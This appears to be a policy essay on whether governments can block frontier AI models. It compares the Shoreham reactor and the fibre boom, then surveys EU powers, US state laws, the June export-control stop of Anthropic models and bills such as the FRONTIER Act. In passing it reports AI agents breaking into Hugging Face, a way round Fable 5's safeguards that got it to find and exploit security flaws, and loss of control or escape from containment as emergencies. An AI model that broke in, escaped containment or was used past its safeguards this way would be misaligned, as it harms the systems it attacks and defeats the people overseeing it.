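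The public authority took over LILCO's electricity network in 1998, along with the debt. Customers in Suffolk County were still paying a 2.5% charge in 2011 to make up for taxes overpaid on the plant, according to the Long Island Press. The authority also hired private companies to run the network. The *Final Report on the Establishment of a Public Power Model* (2023), from a state legislative commission that studied the authority's future, says this arrangement has too often failed customers.

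It is hard to judge whether the refusal made people safer, because the plant never ran commercially. Matthew Cordaro, who led LILCO's emergency planning, told News 12 that an accident would not have affected people nearby. He also blames the closure for increasing air pollution. Chessen and Martell count 11 deaths from American nuclear power in 70 years, though that figure can't show what a serious accident on Long Island would have done.

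The hearings before Shoreham's construction didn't help much, because people changed their minds after an accident at another plant. They could still refuse the plant in the 1980s because the NRC required a separate licence to operate it. But by then LILCO had already spent the money, and its customers, who couldn't switch to another electricity company, paid three-quarters of the construction cost.

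### The fibre boom

In the late 1990s companies laid fibre-optic cable across the United States faster than customers could use it. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the start of the boom to 1997 and the bust to 2000, and attributes both to changes in technology and regulation that made demand very hard to forecast.

One of those changes was a 1996 law that took away states' and cities' power to prohibit any company from offering telecommunications services. Cities could still manage their streets and charge companies for using them. In Washington, so many companies were digging up the same roads that the mayor temporarily banned trenching, as Gerena reported for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. The ban gave drivers some relief, but the city couldn't use it to keep a company out permanently.

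Nobody else was responsible for asking how much fibre the country needed. Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, companies increased the amount of long-distance fibre about fivefold, and new equipment let each strand carry about 100 times as much data, so capacity rose about 500-fold. Demand rose about fourfold. By June 2001 around 95% of the fibre was idle, the Deseret News reported, though the companies said that only fibre they had connected should count. The price of a ten-year contract for one type of line had fallen from $12 million to $1.8 million in two years.

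Investors then stopped paying for more cables. WorldCom, one of the largest telephone companies, admitted to accounting fraud and in July 2002 filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Shareholders, lenders and employees lost heavily in the crash, but customers got cheap capacity, and nobody had to close a dangerous network. The collapse did not create a public power to refuse new cables.

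The fibre boom, like the railway mania, is a useful warning about AI data centres but a poor guide to dangerous models, because investors stopped funding networks only when customers wouldn't pay to use them.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Power lines and telephone cables can't move, so a utility that disliked its regulator could complain or sue, but it couldn't take its network to another state. Data centres are also fixed once built, but a company can copy a model's weights to another country in hours. If a state commission regulated a model as it regulates a power station, the company might soon move the model out of the commission's jurisdiction.

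Utility customers also had no choice of supplier, so price control protected them. AI customers can switch between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the main worry about frontier AI is harm to outsiders rather than high prices. By 1907, people had had 25 years to learn what electricity did and how it hurt them. Frontier models change every few months, so officials have much less time to learn. Congress let the holding companies grow for decades and could still break them up in 1935, but it can't recall a model that anyone can download.

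Amodei's request for an FAA for AI models resembles Insull's speech, since both men headed companies that would be subject to the rules they wanted. But Insull asked for a monopoly in return and Amodei has not, so the danger of regulatory capture is smaller. Officials who can refuse a model could still hold back a small rival for years, as the FCC did with MCI. Amodei's proposal would reduce that risk by covering only models trained with a very large amount of computing.

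Shoreham is the closest comparison, because a frontier model also takes a great deal of money to build before anyone uses it. But a reactor that is refused permission to operate has almost no other use, while a laboratory that can't release a model can use the same chips to train another or to serve customers with an older one. The laboratory's investors would bear most of the loss unless the government had guaranteed its debts. Taxpayers could then end up paying, as LILCO's customers did.

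## Whether any government can stop a frontier model

Suffolk County could delay the Shoreham reactor for years because the plant needed a federal licence to run. No American law requires a licence to train or release an AI model. European officials can force a model off the European market, though they don't appear to have done so yet. The US government has forced one model offline for less than three weeks, using a law meant for exports.

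### What the European Union can order

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The strictest rules cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model that took more than 10^25 operations to train. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents, but they don't need approval before releasing a model.

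If a model worries the Commission, it can take three steps:

1. Its AI Office can demand documents and test the model itself.
2. It can open talks with the company and make any promises the company offers legally binding.
3. It can ask the company to restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it.

The Act calls the last step a request, but a company that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's current rate of sales, 3% would be about $2 billion. The company could challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

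The Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model covers only the European market. A company that withdrew a model from Europe could keep selling it elsewhere and using it for its own research. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. No restriction or withdrawal appears to have become public in the four months since the Commission gained this power. Britain has less power over models, because its AI Security Institute tests them only by agreement with developers and can't block them.

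### Why California and New York can't block a model

Legislators in California and New York have tried to create a power to block the release of a model. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature put a similar ban in the RAISE Act in 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act only after legislators agreed to remove the ban.

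The laws that survived mostly require companies to publish information. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and RAISE takes effect in January 2027. Large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish test results when they release a model and report serious incidents to the state. Officials can fine a developer that breaks these rules, but they can't stop it from training or releasing a model.

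Even the duty to publish requires little. Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, points out in *Congress Should Do Something* that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its precautions briefly and in general terms. Bullock thinks New York's financial regulator might be able to demand more under RAISE, but doubts that it could regulate Californian software companies in much detail. Illinois has passed a law that also requires independent audits, though the companies will choose and pay the auditors.

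According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the strictest state AI bills have failed, and the ones that became law resemble what the companies were already doing.

A state attorney general could still ask a court to restrain a dangerous model under older, general laws on public nuisance or consumer protection. None appears to have tried this against a frontier laboratory over the risk of a catastrophe.

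### What Washington has asked for

Federal policy depends on the companies' consent. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department examine new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). An executive order in early June set up another voluntary programme, in which the National Security Agency tests models for hacking ability. California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* quotes the order's assurance that it creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

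On 29 September the heads of the AI companies came to the White House to sign a one-page accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia all accepted it. The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards, and mentions possible future laws. President Trump called it "morally binding", implying that no court will enforce it. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

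The reported terms don't let anyone outside a company stop a model. The accord may still give the evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI a little more standing, since both companies have promised the president that outsiders will check them.

### Stopping a model with laws meant for something else

On 12 June, less than two weeks after the order that promised no licensing, the Commerce Department used export controls to keep foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been on general release for three days. By Anthropic's account, researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that got it to find security flaws and show how to exploit them. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan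 bill* (2026). The department lifted the controls later that month.

This is the clearest case so far of a government stopping a frontier model, and it shows that officials can get a model offline very quickly, even without a law written for the purpose. Bullock calls it a licensing regime in all but name. He says the vulnerability seems to have caught the government by surprise, the legal basis was questionable, and Anthropic had no due process. Export law concerns who receives a technology, so it is a poor tool for stopping a company from training a model.

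Italy has used privacy law in a similar way. In March 2023 its data protection regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI switched off ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored service about four weeks later, after changing its privacy notices and age checks. The same regulator ordered a block on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025. Neither order concerned the harm the models could do to people who didn't use them.

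The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows the government opposing limits on a frontier model rather than imposing them. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep unreliable suppliers out of defence work. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

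The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), explains that the court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic can lose military business because of the supply chain risk designation, but it can still train models and sell them to anyone else. The government used the designation against a laboratory that wanted more limits on its models.

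### The proposals in Congress

Congress has not passed any of the bills that would give someone a proper power to stop a frontier model. The bills differ most in who could use that power and how much danger that person would have to show.

| Proposal | Who could block a model | When | Test | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Nobody clearly | – | Auditors judge the company's precautions | June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act |
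| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | During development, release or internal use | Imminent risk of more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion of damage | Introduced in July |
| Senate draft (Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar) | The government, subject to challenge in court | Before release | Officials judge the model unsafe; details unsettled | No text published by mid-September |
| 45-day access bill | Nobody, through access alone | 45 days before release | – | Senator Cruz stopped it |
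| Emergency shutdown bill | Department of Homeland Security | In an emergency | Loss of control and other emergencies that officials would define | Introduced in July |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | Release or use | Much the same as the FRONTIER Act's | Leaked in October; Anthropic is revising it |
| Ban Superintelligence Act | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Before development | A permit for advanced AI; superintelligence banned outright | Introduced |

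#### From audits to emergency orders

Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. It would have had licensed auditors examine the largest developers. Bullock found that officials could punish a company for not hiring an auditor or for hiding records, but that it was unclear what would happen if the auditor found the company's precautions inadequate. He opposed the draft because it would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years.

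Their July bill, the FRONTIER Act, supplied the missing power. According to the bill's text, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by Trahan's office, an emergency order would work like this:

1. An auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral.
2. The Secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If there is no time, the order comes first.
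3. The provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, which the Secretary's own department runs.
4. With a full written finding, the Secretary can issue a final order for 90 days and renew it any number of times, each time on a fresh finding.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal court in Washington, which can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

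Defying an order would bring a fine of up to $10 million a day, and wilful defiance could also bring up to 10 years in prison. The power covers training and internal use as well as release, so it could apply to unreleased agents like those that broke into Hugging Face. That break-in alone would probably not have met the test, since nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. Officials would have had to show that something far worse was about to happen.

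The word "imminent" is a weakness because the danger that worries Amodei, AI speeding up AI research, builds over months and may not look imminent until very late.

The bill also covers too few models. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and lets officials raise that threshold by regulation. The summary doesn't mention lowering it. By Kaplan's figures, most of this year's Claude models fall below the threshold, so the bill probably wouldn't have given the Commerce Secretary authority over them.

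The emergency shutdown bill, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, looks better suited to a case like Hugging Face because it lists loss of control as an emergency. Companies would have to build a "kill switch" into their most powerful models or pay up to $2 million a day, and they would pay up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order. A federal cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the bill covers, so much of its effect would depend on regulations that nobody has written.

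#### The Senate's unfinished draft

In September Reuters reported that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their models to prevent catastrophes. The bill would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could go to court. According to Stan's (2026) summary of the report, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the senators were still arguing over how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests.

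The bill for 45-day access would have let officials see a model before the public did. They would have had time to object, and a company might well have listened, but they could not have blocked the release. An earlier Senate bill, which congress.wiki reproduces, came closer to giving the government that power. It would have barred companies from deploying an advanced system unless they handed over information for federal evaluation, with fines of at least $1 million a day. But it required only cooperation, so a company could have complied and still released a dangerous model, at least until Congress added something stronger.

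#### Anthropic's own draft

In June Anthropic asked Congress to let the government block or delay dangerous releases (Quartz, 2026). The draft bill that Politico published on 16 October was much more cautious. Its test resembles the FRONTIER Act's, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) describes it, but the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge to issue the order.

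Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, sets out critics' objections to the bill. A judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or to the evaluators, who would need no licence. The judge would also have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the company, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, notes that nothing in the bill directs the judge to weigh the harm of not blocking it. The bill would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin therefore thinks it would probably be harder to get a court order against a frontier model under the bill than it is today.

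Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft bill put the company's published ideas into legal language and left out others that were too new. He conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough", and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company will rewrite the bill. Mowshowitz (2026) isn't satisfied. He argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a draft a company circulates shows lawmakers what the company would settle for.

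The critics are right that the list of harms is one-sided, but their objection to using a court is weaker. Federal judges can act within a day or two in an emergency, and a president has less leverage over a judge than over a Commerce Secretary. Hashim considers the draft's provisions on AI that escapes containment and on automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's.

#### A permit to train

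The Ban Superintelligence Act would require companies to get government permission before training "advanced" AI. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a new department that would issue the permits, decide what counts as advanced and have full access to laboratories and data centres. The worst offenders could face 20 years in prison.

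*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would make AI companies wait for the state, as the railway promoters did. Advanced development would pause until the new regulator had rules and a way to review models. If the regulator were slow to start, the pause would last longer, and a later dispute in Congress over its budget would also hurt the companies.

The bill bans superintelligence altogether but defines it much more broadly than usual. The definition includes a system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A court might decide that the best models of 2026 already qualify.

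### After the midterms

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants the new majority to make a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence its top priorities. Wilkins doubts whether more moderate Democrats will support the Ban Superintelligence Act.

The change of control removes one obstacle, because a Democrat will replace Cruz as chair of the Senate committee that handles most AI bills. Cruz stopped the 45-day bill and cancelled a committee session on AI before the summer recess. But most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump could veto any of them. Even so, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), from the news site Transformer, argues that strong legislation has become much more likely.

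A compromise would probably follow the FRONTIER Act, which already has sponsors from both parties. Under it, states could no longer impose their own rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident reports. Trahan's office says this is aimed at laws like SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois act. None of those laws lets an official block a model, so the states would lose information and future options, while the federal government would gain a blocking power that no state has.

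### Whether officials would abuse a veto

Anthropic has good reason to fear an official with the power to stop its models. In one year the federal government labelled it a supply-chain risk and forced its best public model offline. Hashim reads the leaked draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself from a "capricious executive branch".

The FRONTIER Act would leave considerable room for this kind of pressure. A Commerce Secretary could threaten an order, officially about safety, to win a concession on something else, such as military use. Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. At Anthropic's third-quarter sales rate, a 45-day halt to all its sales would cost it about $8 billion. Ball's warning about a legal chokepoint also applies to a government that is hostile to a company.

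But officials would still have the power to restrict models if the law stayed as it is. In June they used such a power with no published test, no hearing and no fixed end. The FRONTIER Act would require written reasons and an end date for each order, and Congress would get a copy within three days. The Act would also be the only means by which any federal official, "including the President", could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. Under the Act, June's order might have been unenforceable unless officials had given another reason for it.

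The reply is convincing except for those 45 days, and Congress could fix that problem by letting an order take effect at once and requiring it to go before a judge within a week.

At the moment officials are more likely to neglect a veto than to abuse it. Bullock notes that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical about AI safety, and the FRONTIER Act would put the whole decision in his hands. Bullock would still set up the machinery now, because a government can't train expert staff in a few months if it suddenly needs them. The LessWrong essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill for giving a new under secretary a long list of duties, many due within 180 days, while doing little to establish the office that would carry them out.

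### Whether rivals abroad would gain

When the laboratories called for a slowdown, Trump answered that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't. This is a serious objection to the Ban Superintelligence Act, which would halt advanced development at every American company. The best Chinese models are only months behind American ones, and a regulator could easily take that long to hire its staff.

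The objection is much weaker when a government blocks only one model, because the company's American competitors would carry on and the company could keep working on its other models. Anthropic's revenue rose by almost half in the quarter after the June stop, so the stop did the company little visible harm.

Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security review before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Reviewers look largely for political content, and the rule doesn't stop anyone from training a model, so it isn't evidence that Beijing would halt a dangerous one. But it does show that an AI industry can grow quickly while officials control releases.

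A model is harder to stop when its dangerous ability is also useful. American intelligence agencies would want to keep a model that can break into foreign networks. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, so the Secretary could withdraw such a model from the public while the government kept using it.

### Whether open weights would escape

An order to stop a model comes too late once its weights are public. The method used in June wouldn't have worked on such a model either, because American export rules generally exclude published material.

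Under the FRONTIER Act, an order blocking a model would by default also cover modified versions of it and any later model trained largely on its outputs. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly helped them violate it. That might keep American cloud companies from hosting a blocked model for its developer, but it wouldn't reach someone abroad who had already downloaded the weights.

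For open models, then, a government has to refuse before the company publishes them. Of the American proposals, the Ban Superintelligence Act's permit and the Senate draft's power over releases are best suited to this. An emergency order could stop publication in time only if officials already knew the model was dangerous and the company was about to publish it.

Foreign developers are even harder for Washington to stop. The strongest open models are Chinese, and a company in Beijing can publish one without US permission. The US government could forbid American companies to host it, and most would comply, but people could still download it from servers elsewhere. Stopping the release would take a decision by the Chinese government or an agreement with it.
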